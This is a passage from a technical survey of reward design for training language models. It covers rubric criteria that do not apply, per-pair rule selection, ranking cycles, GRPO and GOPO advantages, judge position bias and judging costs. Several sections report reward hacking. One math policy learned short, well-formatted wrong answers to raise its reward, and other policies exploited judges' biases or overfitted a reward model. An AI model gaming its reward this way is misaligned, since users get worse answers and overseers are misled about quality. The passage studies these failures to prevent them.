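When a criterion describes a mistake, it makes sense to give full marks to a response that doesn't make it. Yazdani and colleagues do this by giving a response a score of 1 on a pitfall it doesn't commit. But they also instruct the judge to count a pitfall as committed if the response leaves out something the pitfall requires. An answer that never mentions a dangerous drug interaction could therefore be counted as committing a pitfall about drug interactions, which is reasonable if the user needed the warning.

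*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) lets the judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion. The developer chooses in advance whether to skip the criterion, score it as zero, give partial credit or treat it as failed. The paper's benchmark runs skip it by default. When a criterion is skipped, the score is the total weight of the satisfied criteria, minus any penalties, divided by the total positive weight of the remaining criteria. If only penalties remain, the score starts at 1 and falls with each one.

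Skipping a criterion can change the score a lot when the rubric is short. Suppose a rubric has one positive criterion, "cites a reliable source", and one penalty, "recommends a dangerous dose". A response that cites nothing and recommends no dose scores 0 if the judge marks the first criterion as unmet. If the judge marks that criterion as impossible to assess, the same response scores 1.

"Cannot assess" may also mean that a response rightly left something out, wrongly left it out, or included too little for the judge to tell. A designer would probably want to treat these cases differently, but all three get the same verdict.

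### Choosing rules for each pair

Some researchers avoid applying a long list of criteria to every response and choose criteria for each pair instead. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, start with 100 safety rules, most of which have no bearing on any particular prompt. They first asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model whether each response followed each rule, yes or no. Its probabilities were unstable when the rule was irrelevant, such as a rule on animal protection applied to a conversation about cybercrime. Adding "Irrelevant" as a third answer lowered the probabilities of both yes and no. The score of a response on a rule is

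P(yes) − P(no)

so a clear pass scores close to 1, a clear failure close to −1 and an irrelevant rule close to 0.

Their method, RuleAdapter, selects the five rules with the highest values of

|ψ_i(y₁) − ψ_i(y₂)| + γ · sim(x, u_i)

where ψ_i(y₁) and ψ_i(y₂) are the scores of the two responses on rule i, and sim(x, u_i) measures how similar the rule's text is to the prompt. The constant γ, set to 2, determines how much relevance counts. Whichever response has the higher average score on the five rules becomes the winner in the training data for a Bradley–Terry reward model. Scoring every pair on all the rules would take 200 ratings, so a small Llama model learns to predict the five rules from the prompt and the two responses.

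Li, Gao and colleagues trained reward models on 1,000 pairs labelled in different ways and tested them on the safety part of RewardBench. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model ordered correctly. In the first test the better response refuses, and in the second it answers a harmless question containing alarming words.

| Rules used for labelling | Should refuse (Do Not Answer) | Should answer (XSTest) | All safety tests |
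|---|---|---|---|
| RuleAdapter's five | 91.2 | 93.2 | 95.1 |
| all 100 | 81.6 | 95.6 | 93.9 |
| five at random for each pair | 79.9 | 95.4 | 93.3 |
| the same random five throughout | 77.2 | 96.0 | 92.9 |

RuleAdapter has the best overall result, but its lead over using every rule is only about nine of 740 pairs. It also did worst on questions that a model should answer, so its labels seem to have shifted the reward model towards refusal. The same thing happened when Li, Gao and colleagues relabelled 5,000 pairs of human preference data, which raised overall accuracy from 91.2% to 93.7% but lowered it from 94.0% to 89.6% on questions that a model should answer. They also compared different numbers of rules and values of γ on this benchmark, so the chosen settings may look a little better than they are.

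Selecting the rules with the widest gaps between two responses provably gives the most information about which response is truly better. The proof assumes that the rules' verdicts are independent once the better response is known, and that a wider gap makes a rule more informative. The second assumption is doubtful when the gap arises because only one response raised a subject.

In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asked for a social media handbook for armed forces. Four of the five selected rules concerned privacy or cybersecurity, which only one response mentioned, and that response won. Both responses were cut off at the experiment's 256-token limit, so the other might have mentioned these subjects later.

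When the judge can answer "Irrelevant" as well as yes or no, a response that doesn't raise a subject effectively scores 0 on it, halfway between passing and failing. Raising the subject helps a response if the judge is more likely to say yes than no, and hurts it if no is more likely. The value given to "Irrelevant" matters more when rules are selected by the size of the gap between the two responses' scores, because a subject that only one response raises can easily produce one of the widest gaps.

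### Writing criteria from differences

OpenRS, the method in *Open Rubric System*, writes new criteria for each pair instead of selecting them from a list. A language model describes how the two responses differ and uses those differences to write weighted criteria, following a fixed set of general principles. For each criterion, the judge gives a verdict v_k from −2 to 2, which is positive if the first response is better. A formula outside the judge then combines the verdicts:

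s = (w_1 v_1 + … + w_K v_K) / (w_1 + … + w_K)

where w_k is the weight of criterion k. If neither response cites anything, the model has no reason to write a criterion about citations. If only one does, the judge can decide whether citing was better than not citing in this particular case, so nobody needs to set a value for absence in advance.

The paper's ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, suggest that writing criteria for the pair helps a lot. The table shows the percentage of labelled preferences that the same 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge agreed with. The first test is RewardBench 2, and the second is the Chinese part of PPE, a data set of human preferences.

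| Version | RewardBench 2 | PPE, Chinese | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| full method | 90.7 | 82.3 | 89.4 |
| sees both responses but skips listing differences | 88.9 | 80.6 | 87.5 |
| writes criteria from the prompt alone | 86.2 | 75.5 | not reported |
| scores one response at a time | 86.1 | 76.2 | 86.1 |

Writing criteria before seeing the responses was about as accurate as scoring each response separately. On these two tests, most of the advantage of comparing responses therefore seems to come from fitting the criteria to the responses being compared.

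The policy trained with the full method also had the highest average over five tests, at 71.3, compared with 69.4 for single-response scoring under the same principles and 68.4 for an ordinary reward model that outputs one score. About half of the lead over single-response scoring came from one test, JudgeMark, and the full method had the lowest score of the three on another, EQ-Bench. The comparison covers only one in-house policy.

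*Open Rubric System* acknowledges that a model may prefer one response as soon as it sees both. The model could then write criteria that favour that response. The criteria would be easy to inspect but would not be the real reason for the verdict.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, also write criteria for each pair, but they learn how to do it from known preferences. A large model first analyses each response separately. It chooses the aspects of quality relevant to that response, such as logic or safety, and quotes evidence for each judgement. The model then compares its analyses of the preferred and rejected responses and writes a short rubric that explains the preference. Liu, Yan and colleagues keep the rubric only if a judge that follows it picks the preferred response.

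They used 3,000 such examples to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write rubrics. An untrained model of the same size then used the rubrics to judge pairs, with an average accuracy of 85.8% on three benchmarks. It scored 76.4% without a rubric and 79.0% with rubrics from a generator whose training examples skipped the separate analyses. More than half of the gain over that generator came from RM-Bench, where accuracy rose from 75.0% to 86.1%. Extra training data helped little, with average accuracy at 85.6% for 1,000 examples and 86.0% for 12,000.

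Short rubrics can correct a judge's obvious mistakes. In one example, a user asked for an executive summary of a company's website, and the judge without a rubric chose a long report that stopped mid-sentence. CDRRM's rubric required a complete answer, so the judge using it chose the short summary. But the filter checks only that a rubric picks the right winner, so, as with Rubric-ARROW, a criterion such as brevity can pass for the wrong reason. Liu, Yan and colleagues tested their rubrics on choosing between responses and left policy training for later work.

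OnlineRubrics, the method in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, uses pairs of responses to find criteria but doesn't give each pair its own rubric. It starts with a rubric for the prompt, often written by people. During training, a model compares eight pairs of responses to that prompt, each with one response from the current policy and one from an earlier version, and writes new criteria for differences that the rubric misses. After merging duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the rubric, and a judge scores every response in the group against the enlarged rubric.

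The table gives win rates for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The third row uses criteria that the same extractor drew from one response at a time.

| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| with criteria added from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| with criteria added from pairs | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

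Criteria created from pairs of responses did better in every column, so comparing responses seems to help even when a judge later scores each one separately. But adjusting for length reduces the gain over human-written rubrics on AlpacaEval from 8.6 points to 2.4. This may be partly because every new criterion has to describe something in one of the responses, and a response without that feature will often get a zero. Policies can then get a higher reward by including more. Some of the new criteria counteracted this by penalising needless detail.

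### How changing the criteria can create a cycle

OnlineRubrics uses the same criteria for a whole group, but RuleAdapter, OpenRS and CDRRM can use different criteria for each pair. Changing the criteria between pairs can make it impossible to rank the responses, even if every comparison is correct.

Suppose three answers about ibuprofen each cover two of three subjects: citations (a), dosage (b) and drug interactions (c).

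| Response | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 6 | – |
| Y | – | 3 | 6 |
| Z | 6 | – | 3 |

Dosage is the only criterion that applies to both X and Y, and X wins on it by 6 to 3. For Y and Z, the only shared criterion is interactions, and Y wins by 6 to 3. For Z and X, it is citations, and Z wins by 6 to 3. So X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. Majority voting across criteria produced a similar cycle in the discussion of Arrow's theorem, but here each comparison depends on a single criterion and involves no trade-off.

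No single score per response can represent these results, because X's score would have to be higher than Y's, Y's higher than Z's, and Z's higher than X's. As in the earlier cycle, a Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score, because the score differences around the cycle add up to zero and the total loss is smallest when each difference is zero.

Pareto ranking also fails if it considers only shared criteria. X dominates Y, Y dominates Z and Z dominates X, so the relation isn't a partial order. POLPO adds up the probabilities of all rankings that agree with the known comparisons, but no ranking agrees with all three of these, so the sum is zero and its logarithm is undefined. This problem didn't arise in Yamashita and colleagues' experiments on programs, because every program had a pass or fail result on every test.

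OpenRS gets one number per response by comparing each response with an anchor, a response it picks at random from the group. This hides the cycle but doesn't resolve it:

| Anchor | Resulting order, best first |
|---|---|
| X | Z, X, Y |
| Y | X, Y, Z |
| Z | Y, Z, X |

Each response ranks first with one anchor and last with another, so chance determines which one training favours. OpenRS judges each pair of benchmark responses in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts conflict. This can detect a preference for whichever response is shown first, but every pair in this cycle would pass the check because its verdict would be the same in both orders.

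Real responses usually share several criteria, so a perfect cycle like this is probably uncommon. Even without a cycle, changing the criteria can distort rewards. If one response beats the anchor on dosage and another beats it on formatting, the two margins come from different rubrics, but GRPO treats them as if they were on the same scale.

### Using one rubric for each prompt

The simplest remedy is to give every response to a prompt the same rubric. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, go further and apply the same ten safety rules to every prompt. They object that learning to select rules, as RuleAdapter does, takes more training data and computation. Instead they set the weights once, using

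w_k = e^(−H_k/τ) / (e^(−H_1/τ) + … + e^(−H_10/τ))

where H_k is the entropy of the ratings on rule k. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if the ratings are spread evenly. The constant τ, set to 2, controls how strongly entropy lowers a weight. Rules with higher entropy agreed less often with human preferences, with a correlation of −0.96 on one data set.

A rule that rarely applies may also have low entropy, because it gets almost the same rating for every response. This weighting would then treat the rule as reliable and give it a large weight in the few cases where it does apply.

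Using one rubric doesn't prevent cycles if a designer still compares each pair only on the criteria that apply to both responses. X, Y and Z could produce the same cycle under one rubric with three criteria. To prevent it, the designer also needs to give each response a value for the criterion that doesn't apply to it. If that value is the same for all three, X, Y and Z have equal sums and the cycle disappears.

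A fixed rubric also loses some of the benefit that OpenRS gets from seeing the responses first. OnlineRubrics is a useful compromise because it uses differences between responses to add criteria before fixing the list for the group. It still needs a rule for responses to which one of the new criteria doesn't apply.

### Making a criterion conditional

A designer can rewrite "the citations are accurate" as "if the response cites sources, the citations are accurate". The criterion then applies to every response, because a response with no citations satisfies it automatically. But this is equivalent to giving full marks whenever the original criterion doesn't apply, and it rewards leaving citations out.

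Adding a separate criterion for citing sources corrects the incentive. Suppose citing earns 1 point and the conditional criterion earns 3.

| Response | Cites sources (1 point) | If it cites, the citations are accurate (3 points) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| accurate citations | yes | yes | 4 |
| no citations | no | yes | 3 |
| false citations | yes | no | 1 |

This order suits a question about medicines, where a false citation is worse than none. Without the condition, the response with no citations would fail both criteria and score 0, below the one with false citations.

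The two weights also determine how reliable citations must be before they are worth including. If the policy's citations are accurate with probability p, citing earns 1 + 3p points on average and not citing earns 3. Citing pays only if p is above 2/3. In general the threshold is

p > 1 − w_1/w_2

where w_1 is the weight on citing and w_2 the weight on the conditional criterion. With equal weights the threshold is zero, so the policy gains by citing even if most of its citations are false. A designer who uses conditional criteria has to choose this threshold, whether or not anyone calculates it.

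### Deciding first whether the criterion should apply

How to score B depends on whether the user's question called for citations, which a judge could decide before scoring any answers. If the question needs citations, B has left out something important and its missing mark should count as zero, so A wins by 18 to 16. If it doesn't, the designer can drop citation quality for every answer, and B wins by 16 to 14.

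If each response's score is averaged over only the criteria that apply to it, an answer can improve its score by deleting its citations. Dropping the citation criterion for the whole group prevents this, because citations then don't affect any response's score. A designer would still want a separate penalty for false citations, since they can mislead the user even when no citation was needed.

The judge should decide whether a criterion applies from the prompt alone. CDRRM uses both the prompt and the response to choose relevant aspects. That may help when analysing finished responses, but if a reward skipped the aspects that seemed irrelevant, the policy could learn to write answers that make its weak points seem irrelevant. RuleAdapter measures relevance from the prompt alone, but its measure of the gap between responses depends on the responses themselves.

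A judge can still be wrong about whether a criterion applies. If it decides separately for each response, a mistake can remove the criterion from one response's score but not another's, which can favour one of them by accident. Deciding once per prompt would at least apply the same mistake to every response in the group.

### Giving absence its own place

The last remedy treats "no citations" as a possible result, alongside accurate and false citations. Autorubric supports criteria with named options and a value for each, so a designer could give accurate citations 1, no citations 0.6 and false citations 0. The value of no citations could be lower for a prompt that needs sources. These numbers are again an exchange rate, but people can see and change them.

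Pareto ranking needs only an order of the responses on each criterion. B still dominates C if having no citations ranks above having weak ones, but the two become incomparable if it ranks below. Either way, every response is ranked on every criterion, so dominance is a partial order again and POLPO can use it.

A designer who doesn't want to choose between these orders can treat absence as incomparable with any citation mark. One response then dominates another only if both have citations or neither does. This also prevents cycles, since X, Y and Z would all be incomparable, but it removes many useful comparisons. B would no longer dominate C, even though B is equally accurate and much clearer, and the only other difference is that C has weak citations and B has none.

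## What reinforcement learning needs from a score

Once a designer has decided how to score a missing criterion, every response has a reward. GRPO compares each reward with the others in its group before using it, and this step loses some of the judge's information. Supporters of rankings conclude that absolute scores are wasted effort. Supporters of absolute scores reply that training involves other decisions, which can't be made from a ranking.

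If three responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Rewards of 8, 9 and 10 give the same advantages, so the update doesn't depend on whether the group's responses are poor or good overall.

The relative spacing of the rewards still affects the advantages. Rewards of 1, 2 and 10 give advantages of −0.83, −0.58 and +1.41. Training now discourages the middle response, which had an advantage of 0 before, because its reward is so far below the highest.

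Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges small differences. Rewards of 7.00, 7.01 and 7.02 give −1.22, 0 and +1.22 again, even if the differences are only noise in the judge's scores. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* instead subtracts the average of the other responses' rewards and doesn't divide. This also removes the absolute level, but it gives −1.5, 0 and +1.5 for rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and only −0.015, 0 and +0.015 for the nearly equal ones.

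### Whether the spacing should count

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, argue that training should ignore the spacing too. Most reward models learn from comparisons, so they are better at telling which response is better than by how much. Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO) therefore keeps only the order of the rewards:

A_i = 2 − 4(ρ_i − 1)/(G − 1)

where ρ_i is the rank of response i, with 1 for the best, and G is the size of the group. The best response always gets +2 and the worst −2, so rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and rewards of 1, 2 and 10 both give −2, 0 and +2.

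Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarisation and chat, using a Skywork reward model. GOPO reached higher rewards than GRPO on training and validation prompts. In the 8-billion-parameter summarisation run, GOPO matched GRPO's final validation reward by step 100. A language-model judge preferred this earlier GOPO policy to the final GRPO policy 52% of the time, so the main benefit was speed.

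Some of GOPO's speed may come from larger updates. The average squared advantage is always 1 in GRPO, but in GOPO it is 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)), where G is the group size, or 1.71 for a group of eight. Choi and colleagues prove that the noise in the gradient grows by the same factor, and they report that the policy moves away from its starting point faster. A GRPO run with every advantage multiplied by 1.31 would help separate the effect of ranking from the effect of larger updates.

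Ranks can also exaggerate a trivial difference. For rewards of 1, 9.0 and 9.1, GRPO gives advantages of −1.41, +0.69 and +0.72, which reinforces both good responses about equally. GOPO, which uses ranks, gives −2, 0 and +2, which reinforces only the response that scored 9.1.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern about training judges in *RewardAnything*. If the true scores of three responses are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two is a worse mistake than swapping the last two. Their training reward therefore penalises a judge more for reversing a pair with a large difference in quality. In GOPO, both mistakes change the advantages by the same amount.

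A compromise is to ignore small differences and limit large ones. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* sets to zero any score within half a standard deviation of the group's average and flattens the rest. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent trained this way fixed 33.2% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 32.0% without either step. This 1.2-point gain is weak support, since the result with both steps had a standard deviation of 1.4 points across evaluation runs.

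If the reward is a weighted sum, GOPO's ranking still depends on the units of each criterion. Ranking on each criterion first, as RLVR² does, avoids this.

### What ranking errors do to training

GRPO and GOPO both depend on the judge ranking responses correctly. If the judge swaps the best and worst of three responses, training encourages the worst and discourages the best. If it gives every response full marks, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing. Yang and colleagues found both problems when language models scored each translation separately.

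The table shows how often judges put pairs of translations in the right order, averaged over five tests with human ratings. Results for a harder test, which contains idioms, slang and specialist terms, are shown separately. In that test, the judge has to recognise that a professional translation is better than one from a weaker model.

| Judge | What it reads | Five ordinary tests | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
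| Gemini 2.5 Pro | one translation | 57.2% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | the group | 66.4% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | one translation | 52.6% | 47.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | the group | 64.9% | 81.8% |
| 7B Bradley–Terry model | one translation | 62.8% | 58.8% |
| 7B judge trained to write marks | one translation | 50.6% | 38.4% |
| 7B judge trained on groups | the group | 62.5% | 73.9% |

Ties explain part of the difference. Judges that write out scores often give several translations the same score, and a tie counts as an error unless the human ratings also tie. The Bradley–Terry model, which outputs a continuous score, did as well as the trained group judge on the ordinary tests. Seeing the translations together helped much more on the hard test, where comparison with a good translation can reveal a mistake in one that merely sounds fluent.

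Yang and colleagues then used the group judge to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Its translations from English into seven languages improved by an average of 7.5 points on BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to a human translation. The gain is measured against the model before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from judging groups.

### Where a fixed standard is still needed

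Suppose three answers about ibuprofen all recommend a dangerous dose and get rewards of 1, 2 and 3. GRPO gives the best of them an advantage of +1.22 and makes it more likely. Subtracting a fixed pass mark of 5 wouldn't solve the problem, because subtracting the same constant from every reward doesn't change the average direction of the update over many samples. This is true even though all three rewards would become negative (−4, −3 and −2).

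A floor does change the result. If every reward below 5 counts as 0, the three answers tie and none is reinforced. If the policy then samples a fourth answer that scores 8, that answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. The floor works only if a score of 5 means the same thing on every prompt, which a ranking can't guarantee.

The drawback is that the policy learns nothing when every response fails. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* takes the opposite approach with Behavioral Self-Rewarding, in which the policy compares its own attempts to fix a software problem, but only those that failed the tests. It looks for signs of progress, such as searching the right part of the code, and can see a correct solution while judging. The resulting bonus or penalty is at most 0.15, while passing the tests earns 1, so a failed attempt cannot outscore a successful one.

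After 400 training steps, this raised the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on SWE-bench Verified from 32.1% to 34.7%. Random bonuses of the same size didn't help in a shorter run. Rewarding the best failure can be useful when a failed attempt contains progress. It is harder to defend for dangerous medical advice, because the policy may have had a safe option that it didn't sample, such as telling the user to ask a pharmacist.

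The effect of the small bonus also depends on how training calculates advantages. If three failed attempts get 0.15, 0 and −0.15, GRPO divides by the standard deviation and gives them advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. The method used in the main experiments skips that division, so the advantages are only +0.225, 0 and −0.225.

The tests provide the fixed standard that the comparisons lack. The paper acknowledges that neither pairwise comparison nor group ranking has a "task-independent absolute quality scale", and suggests combining rankings with rubric scores. Early experiments with rubric scores alone, or with group rankings, showed no clear improvement, but the researchers didn't tune either method.

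Filtering data also requires a standard that holds across prompts. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* gives this as a practical reason to score each candidate separately. For example, Nie and colleagues generate several replies to a prompt and keep the best for further training only if its reward reaches a set threshold.

A separate score may not be comparable across prompts, though. Nie and colleagues found that their reward model gave lower scores in longer conversations. When they chose prompts with low average scores to find difficult ones, they got four times too many role-play and romantic conversations. They switched to choosing prompts whose replies varied most in score. A fixed threshold for keeping replies could have the same bias.

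Training a judge on comparisons can also push its scores towards the two ends of the scale. This happened when Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, trained a judge of generated images with the Bradley–Terry probability as its reward. Widening the gap between two scores from 2 to 4 raises that probability from 88% to 98%, so the judge gets more reward by exaggerating differences it already gets right. Bai and colleagues instead give a fixed reward once a score is on the right side of the other image's average score by a set margin. This rule is close to Rubric-ARROW's and removes the incentive to keep widening the gap.

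Developers also need a fixed standard to compare training runs, because the average advantage in a group is always zero. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has two judges score the same responses every 20 training steps: the judge used in training and a stronger one from a different model family. If the training judge's scores are much higher than the stronger judge's on unfamiliar prompts, the policy has probably learned to exploit the training judge. Developers can also count the criteria that only the training judge marks as satisfied. The paper notes that the stronger judge can also be wrong.

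Yang and colleagues also return to separate scores when they compare finished translation systems. They argue that these scores are reliable when averaged over many translations, and they show the judge a human translation to make its scores steadier.

### What the judgements cost

Comparing every pair in a group of G responses takes G(G − 1)/2 judgements, and checking each pair in both orders doubles that number. The table shows the number of judge calls for eight responses.

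| Method | One overall verdict | Six criteria judged separately |
|---|---|---|
| score each response | 8 | 48 |
| compare each with one fixed response | 8 | 48 |
| Swiss schedule | 20 | 120 |
| compare every pair | 28 | 168 |
| compare every pair in both orders | 56 | 336 |
| rank the whole group at once | 1 | 6 |

Comparing pairs takes more computation than the number of calls suggests, because each call includes two responses. In 28 comparisons among eight responses, the judge reads each response seven times, for a total of 56 readings. Yu and colleagues avoid this repetition by giving the judge the whole group in one call. Yang and colleagues' judge works the same way.

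Pairwise comparisons lengthen training by a smaller percentage when the policy's attempts take a long time. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* used up to 20 comparisons per group of eight software attempts, and training took 19.86% longer. Short chat replies take much less time to generate, so the same number of comparisons would probably increase training time by a larger percentage.

### What sparse schedules and fixed references distort

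The simplest way to reduce comparisons is a knockout tournament, which needs only seven for eight responses. But the four responses that lose in the first round are never compared again, so their order remains unknown. Even with a perfect judge and a random draw, the second-best response has a 3/7 chance of being in the same half as the best, in which case it can't reach the final.

Seeding the draw can reduce this problem. *ArenaRL* (2026) seeds the responses by comparing them with an anchor before a knockout. Policies trained this way had an average win rate of 32.5%, close to the 32.9% for policies trained by comparing every pair. Policies trained with a Swiss schedule or double elimination did worse.

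*WATERFALL* (2026) reports better results for the Swiss schedule. At one stage of training, the schedule produced the same top three candidates as comparing every pair, and it cost $8.48 instead of $15.40. However, the schedule was used to select candidates for further training, where only the top few matter. GRPO uses the position of every response in the group, so a schedule that correctly identifies the top responses can still give poor advantages to the rest.

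Comparing each response with a fixed reference takes only one comparison per response, but the reference's strength affects how clearly the results separate the responses. Suppose two responses have Bradley–Terry scores of 1 and 2. Against a reference that scores 1.5, they win 38% and 62% of the time. Against a reference that scores −3, they win 98.2% and 99.3% of the time, so a judge that only names a winner would almost always prefer both to the reference and rate them equally. Training tends to create this problem, because a policy that keeps improving eventually beats any fixed reference.

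The reference also determines which differences between responses the comparison can detect. If the reference has no citations, two responses with citations may both win on that criterion, even if one cites much better sources. Xu and colleagues found that training results changed with the quality of their anchors. But a fixed reference lets a developer track the policy's win rate over time, which comparisons within a group can't do. If the developer replaces a reference that has become too easy to beat, the new win rates aren't comparable with the old ones.

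### When the order of presentation changes the verdict

A judge that reads two responses may prefer one because of its position. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) tested this with models that compare edited images. When the experimenters swapped the images, a Qwen3.5 judge changed its choice of winner in 60.9% of pairs. When they repeated the question without swapping, it changed its choice in only 10.5%, so most of the reversals came from the order of the images.

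Judges of text have the same problem. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), 55.4% of pairs had different winners in the two orders. Ordinary inconsistency can't explain a rate this high. If a judge picks the response it prefers with probability p each time, the two verdicts disagree with probability

2p(1 − p)

which is never more than 50%. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first response with probability q disagrees with itself with probability

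q² + (1 − q)²

which is never less than 50% and reaches 100% if the judge always picks the same position. The paper estimates that about 88% of one Gemma judge's choices followed the first position.

Ranking the whole group at once doesn't avoid position bias. When a Qwen model chose the best of several images in *When the Judge Acts* (2026), it picked the first one in 44.8% of calls, compared with the 27.8% expected by chance. Reordering the images changed its choice on 54% of prompts.

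In GRPO, this bias can produce large advantages that are unrelated to the quality of the responses. Suppose a judge always prefers the response it sees first, and the developer presents eight responses in the order the policy sampled them. The first response wins every comparison and gets an advantage of +1.53, while the last loses every comparison and gets −1.53. Comparing each pair in both orders would give every response the same win rate and an advantage of zero.

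A solution that takes less computation is to choose the order of each pair at random, as *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* does. This prevents the bias from always favouring the same response, but it leaves noise in the win rates, and GRPO amplifies that noise. Judging each pair in both orders removes more of the bias but takes twice as many judge calls. It can't recover a preference the judge doesn't have, and averaging the two verdicts weakens any real preference.

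Averaging also hides which comparisons the judge couldn't resolve. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) therefore separately reports the pairs for which the winner changes when the order is swapped, or for which the judge declares a tie in at least one order. In training, a reversal might count as half a win for each response, but a developer who sees many reversals should look for a better judge.

### How policies exploit the judge and the sum

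Comparing responses can also draw a judge's attention to irrelevant differences. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) edited responses to add features that judges tend to like but that don't improve quality. These features reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores.

This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, whose judges ranked translations better when they saw several together. But seeing another response can make any difference more noticeable, whether it is a mistranslated idiom or a decorative phrase. Whether comparison improves the judgment therefore depends on how the responses differ. The policy can change those differences during training, so it may learn to add irrelevant features that win comparisons.

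Tripathi and colleagues tested judgements, while Motwani and colleagues studied policies in training. In the second study, which used creative writing, policies trained with absolute scores showed more signs of reward hacking than those trained with comparisons. The evidence therefore doesn't show that either format is safer in general.

A policy can also exploit the way a reward combines criteria, even if every criterion is sound. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with a reward that gave equal weight to a correct answer, the required format and a limit on length. In one run, the policy learned to write short, correctly formatted wrong answers, and between steps 35 and 40 the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

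When the reward is the sum of the scores for correctness, format and length, a short, well-formatted wrong answer earns 2 points. That is as much as a correct, well-formatted answer that is too long, and more than a correct answer that fails on both format and length. The model also learns format and length more easily than correctness, so these wrong answers soon fill the response groups and leave few correct answers to reinforce.

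Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), changes the weights during training. It gives more weight to a criterion whose average reward is low, unstable or no longer improving. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three mathematics tests and scored out of 100.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
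| fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

The fixed weights produced the highest average but by far the lowest accuracy. Anyone who cares mainly about correct answers would prefer the AMRP model, even though its average is lower. Fixed weights don't always fail this way. They raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 8.5 to 15.9, though AMRP raised it further, to 18.6.

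AMRP still doesn't measure which criteria matter, so it would raise the weight of a trivial criterion that was difficult for the policy, unless the designer gave that criterion a lower starting weight. A more direct solution is to reward some criteria only in combination, as *GDPO* did when it rewarded length only in correct answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a more general version, in which criteria are grouped and a response gets credit for a group only if it satisfies every criterion in it.

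Using rankings instead of scores wouldn't necessarily prevent the problem. With equal weights, merged rankings would also put the short, well-formatted wrong answer above a correct one that failed on format and length, because the wrong answer wins on two of the three criteria. Pareto ranking would leave those two unordered, but it could still teach the policy to improve the format of wrong answers. A judge giving an overall verdict could put correctness first if it could recognise the correct answer.

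### Training on scores and evaluating with both

Nie and colleagues at Meta trained their chat models on single-reply scores and evaluated them with both the single-reply and two-reply reward models. They measured how often each new version beat the previous one according to each reward model, partly to detect reward hacking. The two-reply model was slightly more accurate. When both reward models were trained on one randomly chosen label per pair, the two-reply model chose the better reply in 72.5% of the pairs on which three annotators agreed, compared with 71.0% for the single-reply model.

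Nie and colleagues also compared two ways of updating the policy, GRPO and an online version of DPO, in a test with real users. GRPO increased engagement breadth, a measure of how regularly people used the chat characters, by 1.52% relative to DPO. The researchers think this is because GRPO uses the scores of all the sampled replies.

A good result from a reward model didn't always mean that users were happier. The twelfth version won 70.7% of comparisons with its predecessor on prompts from users, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but only 43.7% on internal prompts. In a seven-day test, engagement breadth barely changed, and engagement depth, which measures how much active users engaged, fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted to the reward model.

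Adding a two-reply evaluator gives limited protection against this, because both reward models started from the same Llama model and were trained on the same kind of preference data, so they may share biases that a policy can exploit. After the failure, Nie and colleagues aimed to keep win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%. Engagement improved again in the next three versions, though they had also changed the training data to reduce emoji use.
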